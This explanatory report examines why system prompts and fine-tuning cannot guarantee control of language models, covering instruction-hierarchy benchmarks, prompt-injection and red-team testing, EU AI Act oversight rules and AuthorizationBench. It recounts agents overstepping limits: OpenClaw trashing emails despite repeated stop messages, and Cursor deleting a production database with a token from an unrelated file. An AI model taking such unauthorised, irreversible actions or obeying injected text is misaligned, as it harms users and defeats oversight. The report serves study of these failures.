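# Limits of system prompts and fine-tuning for controlling language models in high-stakes settings

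## What are system prompts and fine-tuning, and what do high-stakes settings require of them?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Companies that build products on these models steer them mainly by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the conversation, or by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples or rewards. Commercial chatbots depend on both methods, which work by making some outputs more likely and others less likely. This hardly matters for a chatbot that recommends films, but it matters a good deal when the output is a drug dose or a command to a payment system.

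### From tokens to a conversation

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this one comes next. Software picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023), in *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, call language models "complex probability-calculating machines". In symbols, the probability of a whole answer y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, to an input x is a product:

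P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The function p depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In the last step, the model gives each token a score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. An exponential is never zero, so every token keeps some probability. Sampling software often discards the least likely tokens, but it filters only by probability, so a harmful token that is likely in a given context remains.

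A language model receives a chat between several parties as one sequence of tokens. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. The roles are "system" for text from OpenAI, "developer" for text from the company that builds the application, "user" for what the person types, "assistant" for the model's output, and "tool" for what a program such as a web browser or a database sends back. Before the model runs, software converts the messages into tokens in order and adds special markers that show where each message begins and ends and which role it has. OpenAI publishes such a format for its open-weight gpt-oss models and warns that they do not work correctly without it. The markers have an effect only because the models were trained on conversations in this format.

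The application sets the role of each message, so a user ordinarily cannot turn a request into a system message by typing "system" above it. But the model receives the developer's rule and a paragraph from a stranger's web page as the same kind of tokens in one sequence, and it processes both in the same calculation.

### What a system prompt does

In everyday use, a system prompt is text that someone other than the end user places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. It usually also lists the tools the model may call, with the syntax for each. The everyday term covers both what OpenAI calls the system message, which belongs to OpenAI, and what it calls the developer message. OpenAI notes in its gpt-oss documentation that most people mean the developer message when they say "system prompt".

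*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes system prompts, which apply throughout a conversation, from user prompts, which mostly concern the request at hand. Model makers write system prompts, and companies that deploy the models add their own. Products such as OpenAI's custom GPTs also let ordinary users write system prompts, but these have lower priority. Models are trained to follow the more trusted source when instructions conflict, a rule known as the instruction hierarchy.

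Developers can change a model's system prompt quickly, because an edit takes effect at once and requires no retraining. Neumann and colleagues reproduce a week of edits from July 2025 to the prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. On 9 July xAI deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. On 12 July it added a similar line. Three days later it added an instruction that responses must not stem from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. In the same month Grok had adopted racist personas and produced hate speech, which xAI attributed to unauthorised changes to the system prompt. If xAI's account is right, a few sentences were enough to change how a widely used product behaved, and adding more sentences was the quickest repair available. It is harder to say how well such repairs work because,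 as Neumann and colleagues note, developers rarely report systematic evaluations of their system prompts.

### What fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning comes after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of general text. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it affects every later conversation, whether or not anyone writes an instruction.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects inputs paired with the answers the model should give. For each pair, the training program computes the probability the model assigns to the desired answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. This minimises the average of −log P(y | x) over the examples. Because P(y | x) is the product given above, its logarithm is a sum with one term per token, and the model learns to reproduce the answer token by token. Developers use supervised fine-tuning to turn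 a text predictor into a model that follows requests. The method needs good examples, and Ji and colleagues point out that in some domains these do not exist or do not capture the behaviour the developer wants.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it generates itself rather than from ready-made ones. Each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Training aims to maximise the expected reward, which is the average of a score r(x, y) over the answers the model produces. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank pairs or sets of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from the rankings to predict which text people will prefer. Its predictions serve as the score. For a 2022 project, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to supply such judgements, according to Ji and colleagues. Anthropic's variant,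 Constitutional AI, replaces most of that labour with a model that evaluates and revises outputs against written principles. The score may also come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. In all these versions, training reinforces whatever earns a high score, so a badly designed score can reward answers that people do not want.

Access to the two methods varies. The maker of a model can use both. A company that pays to use a closed model can write its own system prompt and, if the provider allows it, fine-tune the model on its own examples without having access to the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do both without asking permission, and can also discard the maker's prompt.

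### The two methods side by side

System prompts and fine-tuning are good at setting tone, format and default conduct. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, compared them on one modest task of this kind, making a voice assistant's answers sound like speech. They had another model write 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from Wikipedia passages and simplify each answer until it scored at least 75 on the Flesch reading-ease formula, which favours short words and short sentences. They fine-tuned three models on 9,000 of the pairs and tested on the remaining 1,000. An answer counted as conversational if it scored 60 or more. The models without fine-tuning were given a system prompt that asked for a conversational tone, a maximum of four sentences and a specific Flesch score.

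| Model | Conversational answers, system prompt only | Conversational answers, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 29.4% | 97.8% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 45.6% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.1% | 97.4% |

With only 100 training examples, the two OpenAI models reached about 90%. The small Llama model, which Marquardt and Brule trained on a single graphics card, was more sensitive to its settings. They tried 18 combinations, and with 100 examples three passed 90%, while the worst stayed at 23%, about where the model had started.

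The study's design explains part of the gap. The formula that graded the answers had also selected the training examples, so fine-tuning taught the models to pass this particular test. The prompt contained instructions but no sample answers, which might have helped. All three models are small and date from 2024 and 2025, and a strong current model would probably follow the same prompt better. The sponsor, Restack, sells software for deploying custom models. Still, it is believable that fine-tuning would work better for a style that is easier to show than to describe. The fine-tuned models also ran with a short system prompt, so the better-performing setup combined both methods.

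After training on 9,000 examples, between 22 and 26 answers in every 1,000 still missed the target, even on questions from the same source as the training data. That rate, about one in forty, is acceptable when a miss only means that the assistant sounds stiff.

### Shifting a probability and blocking an action

Suppose instead that the assistant is an agent, a model that acts through software tools over many steps, and that it works in a clinic's patient database under the instruction "never delete records". The model acts on the database by writing a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a function and its inputs, which the surrounding software carries out. A receptionist asks it to clean up a patient's duplicate entries. To use invented numbers, the model responds with a delete call three times in ten without the rule. Putting the rule in the system prompt might reduce that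 to one in a thousand, and fine-tuning on suitable examples might reduce it further. When the model does make a delete call, the software executes it like any other, and the record is lost.

Now suppose the clinic's administrator gives the agent a database account that doesn't have permission to delete records. The model may make the delete call as often as before, but the database returns an error each time and keeps the record, so the likelihood of the call no longer affects the outcome.

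The sentence in the prompt and fine-tuning are both behavioural controls, which work by changing what the model tends to do. The restricted account is an external control. Software or people outside the model apply it, and whether it works does not depend on what the model outputs. External controls sometimes fail. The account may still have permission to overwrite a record with blanks, which is as bad as deleting it, or the administrator may have set the permissions incorrectly. External controls also can't prevent every kind of error. No database permission can make the assistant's summary of a patient's allergies correct, so the clinic has to rely on the model's behaviour or on a person who checks the summary.

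Developers accept the distinction in substance. Ji and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the success of a control may be a matter of degree, measured by how often the model produces undesirable text, and that even the most advanced techniques could not guarantee it never would. Models have improved greatly since then, but OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec still concedes that not all risks "can be mitigated through model behavior alone". Its instruction to take extra care with tool calls that may be difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file, is itself a behavioural control.

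### When the stakes are high

A high-stakes setting is a use in which a single failure can cause serious or irreversible harm. Irreversibility matters separately from severity because people can't fix an irreversible mistake after they notice it. A clinic with a good backup can therefore tolerate a less reliable agent than a clinic without one. The number of uses determines how often a rare failure occurs. If a model fails once in 10,000 uses, a practice that consults it 20 times a day will wait 500 days, on average, for its first failure, while a national service with 200,000 uses a day should expect about 20 failures a day.

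All of this describes how a model is used rather than the model itself. The same model, with unchanged weights, may write a canteen menu and propose an insulin dose on the same day.

European law uses similar criteria. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, reserves its strictest duties, short of outright bans, for "high-risk" systems, and it lets the European Commission add new uses to that list. The criteria for adding them, set out in *Article 7* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), include how widely the system is used, how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, and how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The Commission must also consider how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override it.

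The German regulator's guidance, the Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, describes two ways a system can become high-risk. The first, under Annex I of the Act, covers AI in products such as medical devices or toys that an independent body must assess before sale. The second covers specified purposes within the sensitive areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, and law enforcement. INNOQ's *Annex III* summary adds migration and justice and democratic processes. The legal category is therefore narrower than the ordinary idea of high stakes. For example, an agent that deletes a manufacturer's only copy of its order book does serious, irreversible damage but may well fall outside both annexes.

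### What the AI Act asks of high-risk systems

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* bears directly on system prompts and fine-tuning, though it mentions neither. It requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, monitor its operation, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a safe halt with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, apart from some exceptions in policing and border control. On a plain reading, a system prompt telling the model to stop when asked would be a weak substitute for the stop button, because it works only if the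 model complies.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Providers must declare the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through redundancy such as backup or fail-safe plans. It must also resist attempts by outsiders to alter its outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities, including with inputs designed to make the model err. These requirements apply to the model's behaviour as well as its surroundings, and fine-tuning is one natural way to work towards meeting them. The article sets no numerical threshold, so what counts as an appropriate level remains open. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and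 Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

Neither article applies yet. All the Act's rules were originally due to apply by August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III areas and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. According to its preamble, the delay arose because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to set up their part of the system. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

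The part of the amending law that comes closest to naming the two methods has applied since 2 December 2026. It prohibits placing on the market AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban includes systems built for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The preamble lists refusal training and safe prompt design as examples of safeguards, alongside content filters and usage restrictions. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the prohibited output. A provider may therefore rely on behavioural controls if it can show that they work well enough.

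## Why does a system prompt not bind the model?

A system prompt doesn't bind the model because the model receives it as text, in the same token sequence as the user's request and any tool output. Markers separate the messages, but no step in the computation checks who wrote an instruction and rejects it if the writer lacks authority. An operating system, by contrast, checks a user's permissions before opening a file, however the request is worded. A language model favours the system prompt only as far as training has taught it to. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) write in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* that this precedence is "not directly programmed but learned by models".

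### A preference that varies from model to model

If the preference for the system prompt depends on training, differently trained models should show it to different degrees, and they do. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models 41 pairs of incompatible rules, such as answering in JSON (a data format) and answering in plain prose. When a model received only one rule, it followed it at least 94% of the time. When the system prompt contained one rule and the user asked for the other, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96% across models.

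Balp-Straffon and colleagues also put both rules into a single user message to see how much the system role contributed. Moving a rule into the system message raised the rule's success rate by 45 percentage points for the largest Gemma 4 model, but lowered it by 29 and 26 points for two Llama models. It made almost no difference for Gemma 3 27B, probably because that model's chat format has no system role and pastes the system prompt into the user's turn.

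These models are fairly small, and the rules concern format and style because software can check those reliably. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a leading commercial model follows a safety rule. They do show that labelling a message "system" does not by itself make a model follow it.

Models also rely more on how a passage sounds than on the markers around it to judge who is speaking, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found.

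### The instruction hierarchy as a formal rule

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced the rule that a model should follow the more trusted source when instructions conflict, and ranked the sources as system, user, tool. OpenAI later added developer messages, and its *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the current order as system, developer, user, tool.

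Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule in terms of sets. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of source i, counting down from the most trusted source. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one reply belongs to both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Each source in turn may narrow the set of acceptable replies, but the rule skips any source whose instructions would leave the set empty.

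OpenAI illustrates the hierarchy with a maths tutor. The developer's message tells the model to help without giving away the answer, and the user asks it to solve x² + 2x + 1 = 0 and give just the answer. Suppose a system message also forbids disclosing personal data.

| Source | Instruction | Can any remaining reply satisfy it? | Acceptable replies afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Disclose no personal data | Yes | Replies without personal data |
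| Developer | Help without giving away the answer | Yes | Of those, replies that help without stating the solution |
| User | Help with x² + 2x + 1 = 0 | Yes | Of those, replies about this equation |
| User | Give just the answer | No | No change |

In one acceptable reply, the model factors the equation into (x + 1)(x + 1) = 0 and asks which value of x makes the product zero. The reply "x = −1" is not acceptable.

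The table treats the user's message as two instructions. Read literally, the formula has only one set per source, so the model would discard the equation along with the demand for the answer, and an unrelated reply would be acceptable. Guo and colleagues evidently intend the table's reading, since they write that the model ignores the conflicting instructions.

The lowest-ranked sources pose a harder problem. Suppose the tutor fetches a web page of practice problems, and the page contains a request to end every reply with a link to a certain shop. No higher source forbids links, so the formula keeps the instruction. Few developers would want that. The model therefore also has to judge whether a piece of text counts as an instruction, and *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) points out that the text alone doesn't settle this. An email that reads "please send me the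 project plan" is only information if the user wanted a summary of the inbox, but it is much closer to an order if the user asked the assistant to deal with the day's requests.

The formula describes the behaviour that training should reward, and the model learns to approximate that behaviour. No software runs this procedure when the model answers.

### Training a model to follow it

IH-Challenge, which OpenAI released in March 2026, is a set of reinforcement learning tasks for this purpose. Each task has a rule from a higher-ranked source, an empty slot for a message from a lower-ranked one, and a short Python program that checks whether the reply follows the rule. The rules are deliberately easy, such as including the word "kiwi", outputting valid JSON, or never revealing a PIN. If the model breaks one, the cause is almost certainly the conflict between the two sources, not the difficulty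 of the task. Grading by program also avoids using a second model as judge, which can make mistakes that the model in training learns to exploit.

An attacking model without safety guardrails writes a message to fill the slot. It tries the message on the model in training and revises it based on the grade, up to a fixed number of attempts. The model in training then answers the final version several times, and training reinforces the replies that pass.

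A model could score well on many of these tasks by refusing anything that mentions a password. Guo and colleagues therefore included tasks that penalise over-refusal (refusing legitimate requests). In one, the higher-ranked message gives a password and states that it is not confidential, so a refusal counts as a failure. When they left these tasks out, the trained model's helpfulness score on safety-sensitive conversations was 0.61 instead of 0.77.

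In one experiment, training GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, raised its average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness here is the share of cases in which the reply satisfied the higher-priority rule despite a conflicting message. When the system prompt contained a safety policy, unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Robustness stayed at 86% for conflicts between system and developer messages.

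Chat quality fell slightly. The model's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, dropped from 71% to 66%, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences dropped from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI lists both results under the heading "No capability regressions", which describes the accompanying science and mathematics scores more accurately.

In the most demanding test, Guo and colleagues hired 127 remote workers to make the models break their rules, and let them revise each attack after it failed. For most combinations of model and task type, the workers who succeeded shared a bounty of $510. Training raised robustness to these attacks from 63.8% to 88.2%. This is a large improvement, but the tasks were of the same types as the training tasks, which probably favoured the trained model. By contrast, the trained model got a perfect score on OpenAI's fixed collection of prompt injections, which are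 instructions planted in material the model reads.

### How often the higher instruction prevails

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested a much wider range of models in *IH-BENCHMARK*, running 32 model configurations five times each. All three work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Of the benchmark's 2,688 scenarios, 2,323 contain two conflicting instructions and the other 365 are controls without a conflict. In some scenarios the user contradicts the system prompt, and in others a tool's output contradicts the user.

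| Model | Compliance when the user contradicts the system prompt | Compliance when tool output contradicts the user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Mean of all 32 configurations | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Overall compliance, the average of the two columns, ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. The models averaged more than 96% on the controls, so they could do the tasks when nothing interfered. A model can follow its system prompt quite well and still obey instructions from a tool, as Grok 4.20 did.

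The averages combine kinds of rule with very different compliance rates. Models stayed within the topics and attitudes their system prompts allowed about 94% of the time. They obeyed a ban on one named tool, the nearest equivalent to the clinic's "never delete records", in 89.5% of cases, but a ban on all tool calls in only 53.2%. When a tool's output included an instruction to misreport the information just retrieved, models resisted 45.4% of the time on average. This last result is probably the most troubling for an assistant that summarises patient records, because restricting the database account wouldn't prevent misreporting.

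The scores weight every category of rule equally and don't measure how often such conflicts occur in practice. Each scenario has only one user message, and some of the models already have successors. The best results were close to perfect, so the scores don't show that language models in general ignore their system prompts. But an operator who has not tested a particular model on a particular kind of rule has little basis for guessing where in this range it falls.

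### Position, role and label

Benchmarks of this kind show which instruction the model followed but seldom why. A system prompt differs from a user's message in that it comes first, has the system role, and is usually worded in a way that identifies it as policy. *Position, Role or Label* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) introduces a test called WhoWins to separate these influences. The wording of the instructions stays the same throughout the test, while their order, message role and label vary.

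In October 2026, Laddha and colleagues reported results from 1,080 scenarios and almost 1.9 million replies by 14 open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 families and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. In one scenario, five sources (the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a note saved from an earlier session) each give a different rule for writing field names, such as camelCase or snake_case. Software then checks which style the reply uses. The researchers sent the operator's rule either in the real system message or, with the same label and wording, in a user message, to isolate the effect of the role. They also placed it before or after the competing instruction to isolate the effect of position.

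The order of two conflicting instructions strongly affected which one the replies followed, and the effect depended on whether the instructions were in the same message. Of the replies that followed either instruction, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% did when they were in separate messages.

When an operator's rule that came first in the system message conflicted with a later instruction, Qwen 3 followed the rule in 6% to 17% of replies and Qwen 3.5 in 12% to 42%, excluding replies in which the model took no action. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained on the instruction hierarchy, followed the rule in 63% and 76% of replies. Including replies with no action lowers the gpt-oss figures to 35% and 51%.

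In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the operator's rule less often when the rule was in the system message than when it was labelled text in a user message. The drop ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. It did not occur in formatting tasks, which offered no tools of that kind. The drop may be due to the message role itself, or to the chat formats, which put tool descriptions in the system or developer message, right beside the operator's rule. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

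When the models followed one of two conflicting instructions, at most 2.9% of their replies mentioned the conflict or hedged, so an operator reading the output would rarely learn that a model had not followed a rule.

These results don't cover the closed models behind most commercial products. The companies that host them add system prompts and process the input in ways outsiders can't see, and Laddha and colleagues limit their conclusions to the three model families they ran. Closed models may well do better. In the HiddenLayer benchmark, they averaged 88.7% when the user contradicted the system prompt, compared with 78.6% for open-weight models. When the contradiction came from a tool, the averages were 79.3% and 55.5%. The WhoWins instructions were also mostly single lines that another model had written, while real system prompts are much longer.

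### Rules that get crowded out or lost

A model can also break a rule that nobody has contradicted. Mu and colleagues added between one and twenty simple rules of the form "if this happens, output that" to the system prompt of a text adventure game. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules neared twenty. The conversations were short, and no user was trying to trick the models. Real system prompts that the team collected from two public platforms contained an average of 5.1 such rules.

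Those models are now old, and newer ones surely cope with longer lists, but the difficulty remains. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks in which tags assigned each instruction one of up to twelve priority levels. The instructions conflicted openly, with no attempt at deception. Frontier models such as GPT-5.4 completed only about 40% of the tasks correctly, and the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by more than 8% when only the notation for the priorities changed.

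The instruction-following tasks had about 13 instructions in force at once, and breaking any one of them failed the whole task. A model that obeyed each of 13 instructions 95% of the time, independently, would follow all of them only 51% of the time (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51). The same arithmetic applies when an operator's system prompt has many rules and the model must follow all of them.

Models also follow instructions less accurately as conversations get longer. *SEQUOR* (2026) tracked how well models kept to their instructions over 50 turns. Accuracy declined even when there was a single rule, given at the start. The decline was up to 12% in that condition and two others, though models still performed fairly well at the end. Models did worse when rules accumulated during the conversation than when they received all of them at once.

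Models may be more likely to break prohibitions than requirements. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran a scripted software-debugging session in which the model had to follow three requirements, such as quoting an incident number, and five prohibitions, such as using no bullet points. With 20 extra tool descriptions in the input, Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16. It included the incident number every time. A monitoring system that checked only for the required items would have reported no problem. The amount of text in the input predicted failure better than the number of turns did.

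The result may apply to safety rules, which are often prohibitions. But all the rules concerned formatting, and Gamage didn't test whether compliance with rules about secrets or deletions declines at the same rate. The model read the rules in a policy file at turn 2, so they reached it as tool output, the least trusted kind of text in the hierarchy. Rules in a real system prompt might have lasted longer. One model, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules at any length.

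*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), a study of how agents fail in long tasks, describes agents that stop following an early safety requirement as the task goes on and then take an unsafe or irreversible action. Sometimes the requirement is still in the input but has lost influence. In other cases it is missing, because agent software often shortens a long history to make room, and a summary can omit the requirement.

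### What better prompts can achieve

Developers can considerably reduce these failures by writing better prompts. McCauley and colleagues compared a bare rule with a stricter version, which added a few sentences that ruled out encoded answers and told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. Mean compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. For conflicts between tool output and the user, a detailed warning about untrusted content raised mean compliance from 63.4% to 76.2%.

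The warning's effect varied widely between models. It raised the rate at which Grok 4.20 resisted instructions in tool output from 31.0% to 88.9%, but the rate for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite rose only from 31.6% to 35.2%.

Where and when the rule appears also matters. Gamage reports that repeating the rules before a model-specific number of turns restored compliance. In the WhoWins tests, sending the operator's rule after the competing instruction raised the rule's success rate by 20 to 48 points on Qwen 3 and by 12 to 20 on gpt-oss. But an attacker whose text arrives late gets the same advantage. Reminders may add little for a model with good hierarchy training. Guo and colleagues found that repeating the rule helped the original GPT-5-Mini, while measures of this kind brought the trained version small gains at best, with a larger loss in capability.

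In *Design Behaviour Codes (DBCs)*, Mohan, Nambiar and Janardhan (2026) argue for governing models by system prompt. They wrote a prompt with 150 rules, linked to laws and standards such as the EU's AI Act, and tested it on models from three families with 260 prompts designed to provoke risky replies. Three other models judged the replies by majority vote. The share of risky replies was 7.19% without a system prompt, 7.15% with a generic instruction to be safe, factual and polite, and 4.55% with the 150 rules.

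That is a relative reduction of 37%, and an absolute reduction of about seven prompts in every 260. The contrast with the generic instruction suggests that detail matters. The largest improvements were in overconfidence, faulty logic and invented citations. On jailbreaking, where a user tries to talk the model out of its restrictions, the long prompt did about as well as the short one. Mohan both devised the rules and led the evaluation, and people had not yet checked the judges' verdicts.

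These studies did not test whether a stricter prompt withstands a user who adapts to it. McCauley and colleagues used fixed requests and injected texts. Mohan and colleagues used an attacking model that adjusted its approach over five turns to write the test prompts, but they then gave every version of the system the same finished set. They also tried one fixed text that told the model to override the rules, which raised the share of risky replies to 4.83%.

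Guo and colleagues ran the closest thing to an adaptive test. They hired 127 people to try to make models break their rules, and one target was the original GPT-5-Mini, with OpenAI's usual training and a plainly written rule. About 1.5% of individual attempts succeeded. The testers made an average of 33 attempts per task, and they eventually got the model to break its rule in 36.2% of tasks.

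## How often do agents exceed their instructions when nobody attacks them?

No reliable figure exists for how often agents exceed their instructions in everyday use. In the most direct test, a benchmark called AuthorizationBench, agents did something their user had not authorised in 19.2% of runs. But every task was built around a situation likely to cause this, and some of the tasks contained an attack. Two accidents in early 2026 involved no attacker, and they are the kind of case the benchmark is meant to reproduce.

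### The inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, so her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and manage email, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to".

Yue had given OpenClaw the same job on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. Her real inbox was far larger, and its contents filled the model's context window, the most text it can process at once. OpenClaw then compacted the session, replacing the older part with a summary. Yue explained in a post, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, that this compaction had dropped her instruction to wait.

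The agent began moving mail to the trash in bulk. Yue's screenshots, which Willison (2026) transcribed, show that at 6:00 p.m. she asked what the agent was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and to stop again, in capitals, at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands until she ran to the computer and ended the processes by hand. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

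The instruction that failed was an ordinary chat message. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that OpenClaw also keeps a memory file that survives compaction, so a rule stored there would probably have lasted longer. Compaction may not be the whole explanation, because Yue had earlier tried to delete every line telling the agent to be proactive and said she might have missed one. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after three new messages telling it not to. Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw's software has a built-in response to a message that says only "stop", but all her messages were longer.

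The agent could cause harm because it had permission to move mail to the trash. Yue had asked only for suggestions, which the agent could have made with read-only access. That access would have prevented it from deleting mail even after it lost the instruction.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*), but it is an easy one to make. The weeks of success were real evidence, but they came from an inbox too small to trigger compaction. This is a clear case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which people test a system and those in which they use it.

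### The database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to run reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, deleted the production database that the company's customers depended on. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day.

Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes an agent doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. When a login credential didn't match, the agent set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It found the access token it needed, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to manage web domains. The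 agent sent Railway a single delete command, and nine seconds later the production data was gone, along with the backups that Railway stored in the same volume.

The next morning, the companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect rental cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway later recovered all the data.

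When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. A model generates such text the same way as any other answer, so the confession is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. It is more useful for a rule it quotes, which forbade destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them. The deletion didn't go through git, a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule as worded didn't cover it. An engineer would have seen that the rule's purpose did, but the prompt left the model to infer that. A broader rule against guessing did apply, but it didn't prevent the deletion either.

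The token gave full control of the account, and Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, whereas deletions made on its website could be undone for 48 hours. Crane writes that customers could not restrict a token to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replies that they could limit a token to one workspace or project, but concedes that this option was not obvious when creating one. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the limits belong in the token system and the API.

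### From incidents to a benchmark

Individual incidents show that agents can exceed their instructions, but not how often they do. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about agents, which a language model sorted by type and severity. The model labelled 622 as destructive actions and 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints or knows how many tasks agents completed without incident over the same period. The published counts also leave out posts on X, including Yue's.

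AuthorizationBench supplies the missing denominator by running agents on a fixed set of tasks. In October 2026 Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, a team from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill, collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. They wrote each one up as an "authorization contract" with three parts:

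A = (I, C, O)

I is the user's instruction, C is a list of outcomes that count as completing the task, and O is a list of actions that the instruction did not authorise. A run completes the task if it achieves at least one outcome in C, and exceeds the agent's authority if it includes at least one action in O. The two judgements are independent. In one example, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult an online forum. The agent completes the task by reporting the correct fix, but it exceeds its authority because it first posted the user's confidential code in a forum reply.

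The team turned the 44 cases into working tasks and derived another 242 by changing either the setting, the harm that the unauthorised action would cause, or the pressure on the agent. The 286 tasks covered ten areas, including healthcare, finance and law. Four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, attempted every task in three agent frameworks (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step), for a total of 286 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 6,864 runs. Another model played the user and replied only when the agent contacted it. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the runs, and a human checker agreed with 97 of 100 verdicts on authority.

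### What the agents did

Agents exceeded their authority in 1,315 runs, or 19.2%. They also completed the task in 1,209 of those runs, so an operator who tracked only completed work would have counted those runs as successes. Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework, the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% and did not correlate with how many tasks the agents completed.

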